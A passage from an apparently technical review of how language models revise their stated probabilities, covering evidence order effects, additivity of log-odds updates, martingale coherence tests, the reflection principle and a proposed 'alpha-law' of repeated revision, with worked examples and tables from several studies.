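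Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, found the opposite effect. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions preceded by a short claim from a user, such as "The answer is bank, I assume", and a similar claim about what "documents say". They used the answers to estimate how much the models relied on the user, the document and their own knowledge. On general-knowledge questions, the document's median share was 21.7 per cent when it came first and 35.8 per cent when it came second, right before the question. The user's share was 19.9 per cent when it came first and 29.1 per cent when it came second. Mathematics questions showed the same pattern.

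Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, so the choice of models probably doesn't fully explain their disagreement. The materials differed more, as Han and colleagues used passages from web pages, while Li and colleagues used single sentences with no argument or evidence. Whatever the cause, a forecaster can't correct for order by assuming that models always favour the first source or always favour the last.

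Order can also matter when the evidence contains no conflict. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, showed models a few points from an unknown mathematical function and asked them to predict its value elsewhere. They revealed the same points in different orders, with either the most or the least informative first. For comparison, they gave the points to a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve and calculates the uncertainty of its predictions. The Gaussian process reached the same final state whatever the order, but the language models' final predictions and confidence could differ.

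The language models' confidence also fell before it recovered, and the low point came earlier when the informative points came first. The evidence can't explain the fall, since each new point can only reduce the number of functions that fit. The models seem to have settled on one kind of curve early and then had to abandon it. A forecaster who tested them after two or three points would have recorded high confidence just before it fell.

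### Testing addition directly

The most direct way to test whether updates add up is to compare a model's response to two pieces of evidence with the sum of its responses to each one alone. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports this test and a test of whether order matters. Models read summaries of real biological experiments and estimate how likely a hypothesis is, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell.

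For the order test, the researchers put one convincing item first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and filled the other places with neutral items. For the addition test, they made a mirror image of a supporting result, for example by reversing the direction of a drug's effect. They measured the response to each result alone and the response to both together, averaging the latter over the two orders.

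The table gives results in *decibans*, a unit of log-odds. An increase of one deciban raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 56 per cent, and an increase of three roughly doubles the odds. Ibis0 is a set of models that the researchers trained from Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities.

| Model | Extra effect of an item in first place | Average departure from addition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |
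| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |

The order effects are small. Even for the classifier, which outputs a number directly instead of writing one, moving the item to first place would only change an answer of 50 per cent to about 56. The errors from adding up the single effects vary much more. If the sum predicted 50 per cent for Qwen3 without reasoning, an error of 7.54 decibans would put the actual answer at 85 or 15 per cent. For GPT-5.6-sol, the average error would be less than 2 percentage points.

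Addition therefore works well for the strongest models on this material, but the test covers only opposing evidence. A model that correctly cancels out two opposite results might still give too much or too little weight to two results that agree. Neutral filler also makes the order test easy. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model of human judgment, order matters only when the evidence conflicts, and Han and colleagues found much larger order effects with conflicting documents, though in smaller models.

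Li and colleagues also tested whether the effects of two sources add up, and reported that the combined effect was far smaller than the sum of the separate effects. On general-knowledge questions, a correct claim from the user shifted the models' answer probabilities by 1.63 bits and one from a document by 1.72 bits, but both together shifted them by only 1.74 bits. When the user was right and the document wrong, the shift was 2.05 bits, while the separate effects summed to 7.28.

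These numbers are compatible with addition in log-odds, and a model that combined independent evidence perfectly could produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues measured the shift by its *KL divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities and is never negative. Opposing claims should partly cancel out, but adding their divergences can't show this because neither one is negative. For claims that agree, the measure has a ceiling, because once one claim has made a model nearly certain of an answer, a second can hardly change the probabilities further, even if it doubles the odds.

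### One message or many

A model can receive the same evidence in the same order but in different portions. Under Bayes' rule, this makes no difference either. In BayesBench's simplest task, Samanta and colleagues showed seven models 100 tosses of a coin that landed heads 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, and measured the probability they gave to heads on the next toss. The models were from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters.

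As the tosses accumulated, the models usually moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50 per cent. Larger ones told the three coins apart more clearly but often went much too far towards 0 or 100 per cent.

The smaller models could give visibly different answers depending on whether the tosses came in a single prompt or one per turn. The difference was largest for Qwen 2.5 3B, so Samanta and colleagues varied how many tosses they put in each message to that model.

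| Tosses per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

The model did worst with one toss per message and best with five or ten. This is surprising because both formats gave the total number of heads and tails just before the question, and an ideal reasoner needs nothing else. The researchers had also fixed every model reply as "Noted", so the replies can't explain the difference. Something about the conversation's format changed the answer. The gap shrank in larger models, and Samanta and colleagues did not find one when each message contained a complete item, such as an episode of a story, instead of a single toss.

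A model's final stance can also depend on whether it takes part in the conversation. In another BayesBench task, models followed an account of a personal conflict from an online forum and predicted whether readers would blame the poster. Models that talked with the poster as the story unfolded leaned more towards the poster's side than models that only observed the same evidence. Forecasts based on one-step responses from a passive reading test may therefore be wrong for a conversation, even if the facts arrive in the same order.

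### Whether each single update follows Bayes' rule

A forecaster can add up a model's one-step responses whether or not they are reasonable. If a model always changes its log-odds by half as much as the evidence warrants, the changes still add up to the same total in any order. The same is true of any constant error in size, although repeating updates that are too strong or too weak raises other problems.

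In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) devised the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, a measure for single updates. In one of their examples, a model completes the sentence "My favourite author is" with either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, before and after it reads that the speaker prefers "social observers". The change in the log-odds between the two names is the observed update. The researchers also measure how likely the model considers the remark about social observers if the favourite author is Austen and if it is Shakespeare. The logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities is the expected update, which is the one Bayes' rule requires. The coefficient is the correlation between observed and expected updates across 6,460 such cases.

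Imran and colleagues tested models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. Among the models they list in detail, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Across all the models, it had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. The observed updates were too small throughout, with the listed models moving between 0.30 and 0.48 units for each unit of expected change. The researchers suspect this is partly because the evidence sentences were much less probable as text than the names.

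The coefficient doesn't measure this shortfall, because shrinking every update by the same factor doesn't change a correlation. It also compares updates one at a time, so even a perfect score would not show that a model gives the same answer when the order of the updates changes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to both the stated and internal beliefs of models playing games.

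Recent models follow Bayes' rule much more closely when they can calculate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used a simulated laboratory where a model has to identify a fictional protein from a series of measurements. The researchers set the starting probabilities and the chances of each result, so they could calculate the right answer after every measurement. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten measurements. When they could run code, they also closely approximated answers that have no exact formula.

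For tasks of this kind, adding log-odds should predict a current reasoning model's final answer very well. Questions of opinion don't come with the likelihoods this calculation needs. To calculate how far an article on a plastic bag ban should move it, a model first has to estimate how likely such an article would be if the ban worked and if it didn't, and that estimate may depend on what it has just read.

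### Stated certainty

Addition also requires a starting probability that evidence can change. A probability of 100 per cent has infinite log-odds, so under Bayes' rule no finite amount of evidence can lower it. Models often give extreme probabilities. In Jhang's three main models, between 25 and 42 per cent of direct answers were at or below 5 per cent or at or above 95 per cent.

A stated 100 per cent is usually a rounded number, so a forecaster can't tell from it how far opposing evidence should lower the model's confidence. A model at 99.5 per cent and one at 99.99 per cent may both output "100%", but evidence of 50 to 1 against the claim should take the first to 80 per cent and the second only to 99.5. The effect of supporting evidence is even harder to measure, because when the stated figure is already 100 per cent, a strong document and a worthless one both leave it unchanged. A forecaster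 would record no effect for either, though the strong document could still affect the model's answer later, after an opposing argument has lowered it to 60 per cent.

Jhang tried to avoid extreme answers by asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them. This reduced the share of extreme answers from 29.6 to 4.3 per cent in Qwen3-8B, from 42.0 to 4.9 per cent in OLMo-2-7B and from 25.2 to 14.4 per cent in gpt-6.1-sol. But it also made the models less responsive to the evidence. The average movement in the expected direction fell from 18.6 to 10.7 points in Qwen3-8B and from 20.0 to 6.3 in OLMo-2-7B, but only from 25.3 to 22.8 in gpt-6.1-sol. With the two smaller models, a forecaster who uses this method gets starting points with more room to move, but much weaker one-step responses to add to them.

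## Why a coherent reasoner's change of mind cannot be forecast

Adding up changes in log-odds gives a forecast only if the forecaster knows which updates are coming. Suppose a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule gives a 50 per cent probability to the claim that the plastics ban reduces litter. It is waiting for a report that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A favourable report will raise its probability to 80 per cent, and an unfavourable one will lower it to 20. The reasoner considers the two equally likely, so its possible next probabilities average 50 per cent, the same as its current one.

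A sequence of beliefs is a *martingale* if the expected next belief always equals the present one. Suppose a report can turn out in two ways, *e*₁ or *e*₂. For any claim *H*, consistent probabilities satisfy:

P(*H*) = P(*e*₁) × P(*H* | *e*₁) + P(*e*₂) × P(*H* | *e*₂)

Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner moves to P(*H* | *e*₁) after learning *e*₁ and to P(*H* | *e*₂) after learning *e*₂. The right-hand side is therefore the average of the possible next beliefs, weighted by how likely the reasoner considers each report. The same equation applies at every later step, so the expected belief after a hundred reports is also the present one. As Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, a reasoner that expected its estimate to rise would already have raised it.

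A rise can still be more likely than a fall. Suppose the first report was favourable, and the reasoner, now at 80 per cent, awaits a second, independent report of the same quality. There is a 68 per cent chance that the report will be favourable, which would raise the reasoner's confidence to 94.1 per cent, and a 32 per cent chance that it will be unfavourable, which would lower it to 50. The rise would be about 14 points and the fall 30, so the average outcome, weighted by these chances, is still 80 per cent.

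### Predictable to whom

The martingale condition concerns only forecasts based on what the reasoner itself knows, so someone who knows more can predict better. Someone who has already read the first report can predict the reasoner's next belief exactly. A forecaster who knows that the ban does reduce litter but has not seen the report should give an 80 per cent chance that the reasoner will move to 80 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it will move to 20. The forecaster should therefore expect a belief of 68 per cent on average, whereas the reasoner's own forecast is 50 per cent.

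The reasoner can also foresee how far it will move. In the first example, it is certain to move by 30 points. Augenblick and Rabin, whose work Akke and colleagues build on, showed that a martingale's average squared movement equals the average fall in its uncertainty. For a yes-or-no claim with probability *p*, the uncertainty is *p* × (1 − *p*). In the example, it falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16, which equals the squared movement, 0.3².

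Because uncertainty starts at no more than 0.25 and cannot fall below zero, a coherent reasoner averages fewer than three 30-point swings per sequence, however long the sequence is. A model that regularly swings between 50 and 80 per cent is not updating coherently, and a forecaster can predict its next swing.

### The reflection principle and its exceptions

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a related norm of rational belief called *reflection*. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as:

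Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*

Cr₀ is the agent's present degree of belief and Cr₁ is its later degree of belief. If the agent supposes that it will later believe *A* to degree *r*, then under that supposition it should believe *A* to degree *r* now. Its present degree of belief in *A* should therefore equal the expected value of its later degree of belief.

Van Fraassen defended the principle with an argument about bets. In a simple version, an agent assigns a claim a probability of 50 per cent but is certain that it will assign 80 per cent next week. Today it considers 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, so it is willing to sell one at that price. Next week it will be willing to buy the ticket back for 80 cents, losing 30 cents whether or not the claim is true.

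Critics replied with cases where an agent can foresee a change of belief and should not adopt it in advance. Most of their examples, as van Fraassen (1995) observed, resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind. Briggs collects several:

- David Christensen imagines a drug that makes people 99 per cent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is about to take it should not already believe this.
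- William Talbott describes a person eating spaghetti who knows that they will later forget the meal, and remember only that they eat spaghetti one night in ten. They will then give it 10 per cent, but should be nearly certain now.
- In a story by Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether to take a traveller to Shangri-la by the mountains or by the sea. If they go by sea, the monks will replace the memories of the trip with memories of mountains. A traveller on the mountain path is sure of the route now but will be only 50 per cent sure on arrival, although the memories will be genuine.

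Briggs concludes that an agent has to obey reflection only if it is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. If it is nearly certain, it should come close to obeying. The betting argument doesn't undermine this conclusion. A person who expects to take Christensen's drug would also lose money by selling a ticket on their ability to fly and buying it back later, but their present beliefs are consistent, and they have good reason to distrust their future judgment. In *Reflections on reflection*, Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock argue that the principle is less counterintuitive than it seems. As Briggs describes their account, reflection fits a reasoner who sometimes misjudges evidence but expects to overestimate it as much as to underestimate it.

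These exceptions are useful to a forecaster because each describes a change of belief that someone can predict. Forgetting has a close parallel in language models. If a chat system replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary that omits a document, the model's stance will probably move back towards what it was before the model read the document. Arntzenius's traveller also has a parallel, since a developer can write replies and present them as the model's earlier ones, and the model may be unable to tell them from its own.

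### What counts as a test

An agent can satisfy the martingale condition without being a good reasoner. A model that answers 50 per cent whatever it reads satisfies it. A model that ignores the evidence and moves up or down five points on the toss of a fair coin, stopping if it reaches 0 or 100, also satisfies it. This second model would also pass the test that compares movement with uncertainty, because the equality that test checks holds for every martingale.

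Experiments with one-sided documents don't test the condition. Suppose a researcher gives a model ten articles favouring the plastics ban, and its rating climbs from 50 to 90. The condition concerns an average over all the articles a reasoner had reason to expect, and the researcher has left out the unfavourable ones. A coherent reasoner who didn't know about the selection would also raise its rating. One who did know could learn only from the articles' details, not from their being favourable, because the researcher would have chosen favourable articles whether or not the ban worked.

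A fair test therefore needs evidence that nobody has selected for its direction. One solution is to let the model generate the evidence itself.

### The first tests on language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) takes this approach, using the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have results. A model can predict the next patient's outcome directly, or it can first invent results for other patients without results. The invented results contain no new information, so the two methods should give the same average prediction over many repetitions. If they don't, the model has changed its prediction because of results it invented, which Falck and colleagues call an *introspective hallucination*.

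Two checks follow from the martingale condition. First, the average generated value must be the same at every position in the sequence. Second, each value must be related to the next one exactly as strongly as to later ones, so a model that tends to repeat its last output can fail even if its averages stay flat. A separate check measures whether the model's uncertainty shrinks at the right rate as it receives more real data.

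The tests compared the models with an ideal reasoner like the one in the coin example. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the tests, GPT-4.

| Data in the prompt | Values the model added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 zeros and ones, with a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of a one | 25 or 100 | Mostly no violation over 25 values, except in GPT-4; more violations over 100 |
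| 100 numbers from a bell curve centred on −1 | 50 | Clear violations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Statements about a symptom and a disease in 80 patients | 40 | Violations in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly than an ideal reasoner's as the amount of data grew. Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

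Failures over long sequences are weaker evidence than failures over short ones because errors compound. A model with a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step has a 63 per cent chance of at least one within 100 steps, so it could show a violation even if it usually updates well. Falck and colleagues kept most sequences short and removed outliers for this reason. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the tasks were artificial, so the results are limited evidence of how current models handle ordinary questions.

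### Answering the same question a hundred times

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to multiple-choice questions using *predictive resampling*, a statistical method that draws a value from the current prediction, adds it to the data, predicts again and repeats. If the predictions form a martingale, each run eventually settles on a final belief. Across runs, these final beliefs average to the present one, and their spread shows how much the belief could still change. According to *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025), this spread matches the uncertainty in a standard Bayesian analysis when the order of the data does not matter.

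In the coin example, the reasoner who has seen two tosses and the one who has seen forty both put the probability of heads at 50 per cent. If each keeps generating tosses from its own predictions, the first reasoner's final beliefs will have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points across many runs, and the second's about 8. A forecaster who can run a coherent model forward this way can learn how far its stance may move, but not in which direction.

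Kim and colleagues asked a model to write a list of 100 answers to the same question, each drawn at random from the probabilities it gave the options. After each answer, they measured the probabilities for the next one. The list contains no new evidence and no challenge such as "Are you sure?", which can lower a model's accuracy, so the average probabilities should stay constant. When Llama-3.1-8B answered a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning problems, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off.

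Kim and colleagues suggest that a model estimates its uncertainty from its earlier answers, and that a few answers are too few for this to work. They found that starting the list with *seed answers* reduces the early drift. These are the model's replies to the question when it is asked several times in separate conversations.

A flat average does not prove that the martingale condition holds. A model might move to 40 per cent whenever it is at 60, and to 60 whenever it is at 40. If half of the runs start at each level, the average is always 50, yet anyone who knows the present belief can predict the next one. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the prediction for the next answer with predictions for later answers, starting from the same partial list. Seed answers narrowed the gap between these predictions in both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on three sets of questions, and also narrowed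 it in the larger OLMo-3.1-32B.

The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in per cent. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and TinyMMLU is a small subset of a broad knowledge test.

| Method | TinyMMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Long list, no seed answers | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
| Long list, one seed answer | 59.2 | 77.8 | 74.0 |
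| Long list, five seed answers | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed answer | 62.3 | 81.5 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuned, five seed answers | 62.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

Kim and colleagues interpret the stable state as a true belief that the model cannot reach at once. The second row makes this hard to accept, because without seed answers the model settled on beliefs that were far less accurate than its ordinary answers. On CommonsenseQA, the two must have disagreed on at least 28% of questions. The instruction to write a list of random draws may itself have changed the answers. Even so, a model's stable stance may be far from the one it would give if simply asked.

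### Training models to be coherent

The last two rows of the table show a method that Kim and colleagues call *martingale amortization*. It trains the model's early predictions to match the ones it would make a few answers later. For each training question, the model continues a list of answers several times. The researchers average its predictions at a later position, up to six answers ahead, and adjust the weights to bring an earlier prediction closer to that average. The aim is for the model to give its settled prediction without first generating a long list.

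Kim and colleagues prove that if the predictions for different positions differ by at most ε (measured by KL divergence), violations of the martingale condition cannot exceed a constant times √ε. Cutting ε to a quarter of its value halves this limit. In practice, training on CommonsenseQA questions reduced the drift on all three sets of questions in both smaller models. This training worked better than seed answers alone, and combining the two worked best.

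The method never shows the model which answer is correct, so the beliefs it makes consistent may still be inaccurate. Its effect on *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was mixed. On CommonsenseQA, the average gap between the two was 10.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary answers and 6.7 after fine-tuning with five seed answers. But on ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning with one seed answer widened the gap from 12.5 to 19.4 points.

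Huang and colleagues trained models with a penalty for reacting to relayed evidence, and used the exact Bayesian answer as a standard outside the model. In a simulation, they repeated relayed evidence more often when the model was more confident, as might happen when users pass on confident answers. After three rounds, the model received one new observation. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced the drift during the repetitions, the error in the response to the new observation, and the final error by 65 to 77 per cent for Qwen3-4B and by 79 to 91 per cent for Phi-4-mini.

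### Predicting the change from the present belief

Another way to avoid selected evidence is to compare many questions and see whether a model's present belief predicts how it will change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line to the data:

change in belief = *M* × present belief + constant

For a coherent reasoner, the slope *M* is zero. A positive slope means that higher beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones, which He and colleagues call *entrenchment*. With a slope of 0.10, a belief of 80 per cent gains 3 points on average relative to a belief of 50 per cent at each step. A zero slope does not rule out other violations. If every belief rose by 5 points, the change would be completely predictable but the slope would still be zero.

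He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts of future events, disputed opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept research papers. The models reasoned in writing, and GPT-4o estimated the belief expressed at each step. The researchers ran each model with three system prompts on each subject, and the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. On the forecasting questions, predictions tended to be less accurate for combinations with slopes further from zero.

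The pattern was weaker when two copies of a model debated each other. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

Some of the apparent entrenchment may come from writing style. A model may open with a cautious sentence and end with a firm conclusion even though its confidence has not changed. Two human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4o's estimates, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but they were also judging the text, so their agreement does not rule out this explanation.

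Akke and colleagues found the opposite pattern when models received new data. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on simulated laboratory work, such as finding the best ingredients and temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of experiments and saw the results. A second model then read the first model's reasoning and estimated the probability the first model assigned to each option being part of the best combination.

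Akke and colleagues also corrected for measurement noise, which biases this kind of test. If a measurement happens to overstate a belief, the next one will probably be lower, so even a coherent reasoner seems to retreat from its high beliefs. In their simulation of a reasoner that followed Bayes' rule exactly, noisy measurements produced a slope of −0.035. Their correction, which uses the belief measured one round earlier, brought it to 0.002. Such noise pushes the slope down, so it can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

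Even after the correction, the slope was negative in every round and beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, which means the models overreacted to the data. The overreaction was similar whether the prompt named the real chemicals or replaced them with unrelated words such as "Lamborghini" and "birch", so knowledge of chemistry does not explain it.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so the difference in results may not be due to the new data alone. If it is, a forecaster should expect higher beliefs to rise relative to lower ones while a model reasons without new evidence, and to fall relative to them when results arrive. In the laboratory task, beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds, so a forecaster who measured only the first change would overestimate later ones.

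## Whether repeated revision settles down or grows

If changes in a belief shrink over a sequence of updates, as they did in the laboratory task, the belief may be approaching a *fixed point*, a value that a further update of the same kind leaves unchanged. A forecaster who knows the fixed point, and knows that the belief will reach it, hardly needs to know the starting stance or the exact number of updates. But some beliefs never settle, and a single update may not show whether a belief will settle.

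Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *The α-Law of Observable Belief Revision in Large Language Model Inference*, propose a rule that covers both outcomes. For a claim that is either true or false, it is:

new log-odds = α × (old log-odds + evidence)

The evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and α is a positive number that describes the model. Bayes' rule is the case where α equals 1. With α below 1, the new log-odds fall short of the sum that Bayes' rule requires, and with α above 1 they overshoot it.

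### How one step becomes ten

Suppose a model receives ten reports, each of which favours by 60 to 40 the claim that the plastics ban reduces litter. Each report is worth about 0.41 in log-odds. The table shows the model's probability after one report and after all ten.

| α | One report, from 50% | Ten reports, from 10% | Ten reports, from 50% | Ten reports, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 57.5% | 73.6% | 75.9% | 78.1% |
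| 1 | 60.0% | 86.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| 1.16 | 61.5% | 58.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The three models start at 50 per cent and are only four points apart after one report. After ten, the first is still substantially uncertain and the third is almost certain.

With an α of 0.75, the fixed point is 77.1 per cent, or log-odds of 1.22. Another report raises the log-odds to 1.62, and multiplying by 0.75 brings them back to 1.22. In general, the fixed point is α/(1 − α) times the evidence from one report. When α is 0.75, that multiple is three, so however many reports the model receives, it settles where a Bayesian reasoner would be after three. When α is 0.9, the multiple is nine and the fixed point is 97.5 per cent. Yet after one report, the model with an α of 0.9 would be at 59.0 per cent, only 1.5 points above the other model. A forecaster who estimated these probabilities from ten repeated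 answers could not tell the two models apart.

An update is a *contraction* if it brings any two starting stances closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Under this rule, if two copies of a model start from different stances and receive the same evidence, the difference between their log-odds is multiplied by α at each step. The difference shrinks when α is below 1, stays the same when α is 1, and grows when α is above 1. The first row of the table ends within a range of five points because its α is below 1.

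When α is 1.16, the rule also has a fixed point, at 5.0 per cent, but any model that starts near it moves away. After ten favourable reports, a model that began at 6 per cent would be at 10.8 per cent. One that began at 4 per cent would have fallen to 1.8 per cent, because the rule amplifies its initial doubt more than the evidence reduces it.

α also determines how the order of evidence affects the result. Suppose a model at 50 per cent reads one report that favours the claim by 80 to 20 and another that opposes it equally strongly. With an α of 0.75, it ends at 43.5 per cent if the favourable report comes first and 56.5 per cent if it comes last (a recency effect). With an α of 1.16, the favourable report has more influence when it comes first (a primacy effect). Only an α of 1 gives 50 per cent in both orders. If the rule holds, a test with two opposing messages can be used to predict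 whether repeated updates will settle or grow.

### What the one-step data measure

Farmer and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 on questions from four science, mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Each model stated a probability for every candidate answer, saw the result of a check against the correct answer, and stated its probabilities again. The researchers expressed the check as numerical evidence by assigning 90 per cent to the correct answer and dividing the other 10 per cent among the rest. They estimated α as the slope of a line relating the new log-probabilities to the sum of the old ones and the evidence.

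The first version of the paper reports 4,975 problems, but this total counts each question once for every model that answered it. It also includes 1,054 records from Gemini 2.5, which the researchers excluded because a fallback formula had supplied most of that model's revised probabilities. The remaining 3,921 records gave eight estimates of α, one for each combination of model and benchmark. They ranged from 1.03 to 1.31 and averaged 1.16.

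These values depend on the strength the researchers assigned to the check. If a model moves from 50 to 93 per cent after a check coded as 90 per cent, its α is 1.18. Coding the same check as 95 per cent would give an α of 0.88. In the researchers' sensitivity analysis, α fell from 1.46 to 0.70 as the coded strength rose from 51 to 99 per cent. The models' answers were the same throughout, so the coding alone determined whether the rule predicted settling or growth. At the standard coding of 90 per cent, the pooled α was 1.03.

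The rule also gives the old belief and the evidence the same weight, which need not be true. A more general version is:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b* × evidence

Only *a* determines whether different starting stances come closer together. A model at 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, so its first response depends on *b* but not on *a*. For example, two models with a *b* of 1 but different values of *a* both move from 50 to 60 per cent after the first report. After ten reports, the model with an *a* of 1 reaches 98.3 per cent. The model with an *a* of 0.75 reaches 82.2 per cent and would not pass 83.5 per cent however many more reports it received.

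Farmer and colleagues also fitted this general version, but could hardly separate the two weights where the models' initial probabilities were nearly equal. The average of 1.16 may therefore mostly reflect how strongly the models respond to a check, which does not affect whether repeated revision settles.

To measure *a*, a forecaster has to give the same update to a model at different starting stances. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how a model revises an answer after using an external tool, with a rule where *a* and *b* sum to 1. Suppose the tool's result supports an answer at 70 per cent and both weights are one half. A model that starts at 50 per cent rises to 60.4, and one that starts at 90 falls to 82.1. The same evidence moves both models towards the fixed point of 70 per cent. The paper reports that tool evidence had this kind of dependence on the model's earlier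 belief across four reasoning benchmarks.

A forecaster could calculate the weights and the fixed point from those two responses alone, then use them to calculate the result of any number of identical updates. This is about the best case for predicting a sequence from single steps. The calculation assumes that the weights stay constant and that how the model reached 90 per cent doesn't matter.

### How quickly old evidence fades

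Experiments with long sequences of data can estimate more directly how much weight a model gives to earlier data. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models 100 coin flips, with a 75 per cent chance of heads in the first half and 25 per cent in the second. After each flip, they measured the model's probability of heads on the next flip. They compared these probabilities with those of a reasoner that multiplies its counts of earlier heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip. A γ of 1 gives every flip equal weight, and a lower γ makes older flips count for less.

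The best-fitting γ was below 1 for all eight open-weight models and ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.88 before instruction tuning and 0.47 after. When γ is below 1, all the evidence together can count for no more than 1/(1 − γ) flips, which is about 8.4 flips for Llama before tuning and 1.9 after. After a long sequence, the latest flip alone would make up about 12 per cent of the estimate before tuning and 53 per cent after. Even if the coin never changes, such an estimate keeps moving within a stable range and never settles on one value. A forecaster could predict that range, but would need to know the last few flips to predict the estimate itself.

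Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found the same kind of fading with dice rolls and with numbers drawn from a bell curve. Their rule gives full weight to new evidence and a fitted weight to the old belief. The fitted weight was below 1 for every model they tested, and lower in versions trained to follow instructions.

In both experiments, however, the source of the data changed halfway through, so forgetting old data was right. A Bayesian reasoner that considered such a change possible would also discount older flips. The models were small and date from 2024 or earlier. The results are therefore weak evidence that a current model would discount the first of ten documents about a question whose answer stays the same.

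### Whether α falls as revision continues

If α stayed at 1.16, beliefs would grow more extreme without limit. Farmer and colleagues argue that α falls as revision continues, which prevents this. They had GPT-4 revise its answers to 198 graduate-level science questions over seven steps, with simulated feedback at each step. Its α was 0.84 at the first step and 0.54 at the seventh, with a geometric mean of about 0.75. If two copies of a model started from different stances and received the same evidence, seven steps at that average would reduce the difference between their log-odds to about 13 per cent of its original size.

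The first version of the paper concludes that individual revisions are slightly unstable but long sequences settle, though its data do not show both in any one model. GPT-4's α was already below 1 at the first step, while on the same questions GPT-5.2 had an α of 1.24 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 1.18. The difference may come from the models or from the simulated feedback. Farmer and colleagues list a multi-step test of the two newer models as future work.

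A falling α also moves the fixed point. Suppose a model starts at 50 per cent and receives seven of the 60:40 reports while its α falls evenly from 0.84 to 0.54. Its probability would rise to 68.7 per cent after the fourth report, then fall to 64.4 per cent by the seventh, even though every report favours the claim. A forecaster who had seen only the first four updates would expect a further rise.

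In a revised version of their paper, Farmer and colleagues ran a repeated test on GPT-5.2 with the same prompts and coding at every stage. The estimates of α differed between stages and varied greatly between questions. They do not treat these differences as evidence of settling. They present the rule as a description of how a model's stated probabilities change under particular prompts and codings, and conclude that no single α fits all of those prompts and codings.

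The rule describes a single step fairly well. On questions the researchers had not used to fit it, its squared error was 23 per cent lower than a simple Bayesian baseline's. With α fixed at 1, the reduction was only 15 per cent. Higher values of α tended to go with worse calibration. Across four ways of prompting, α rose from 1.03 to 1.26 while the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 11 to 21 percentage points. These results don't test whether the rule can predict the end of a sequence.

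### How the distance to the fixed point shrinks

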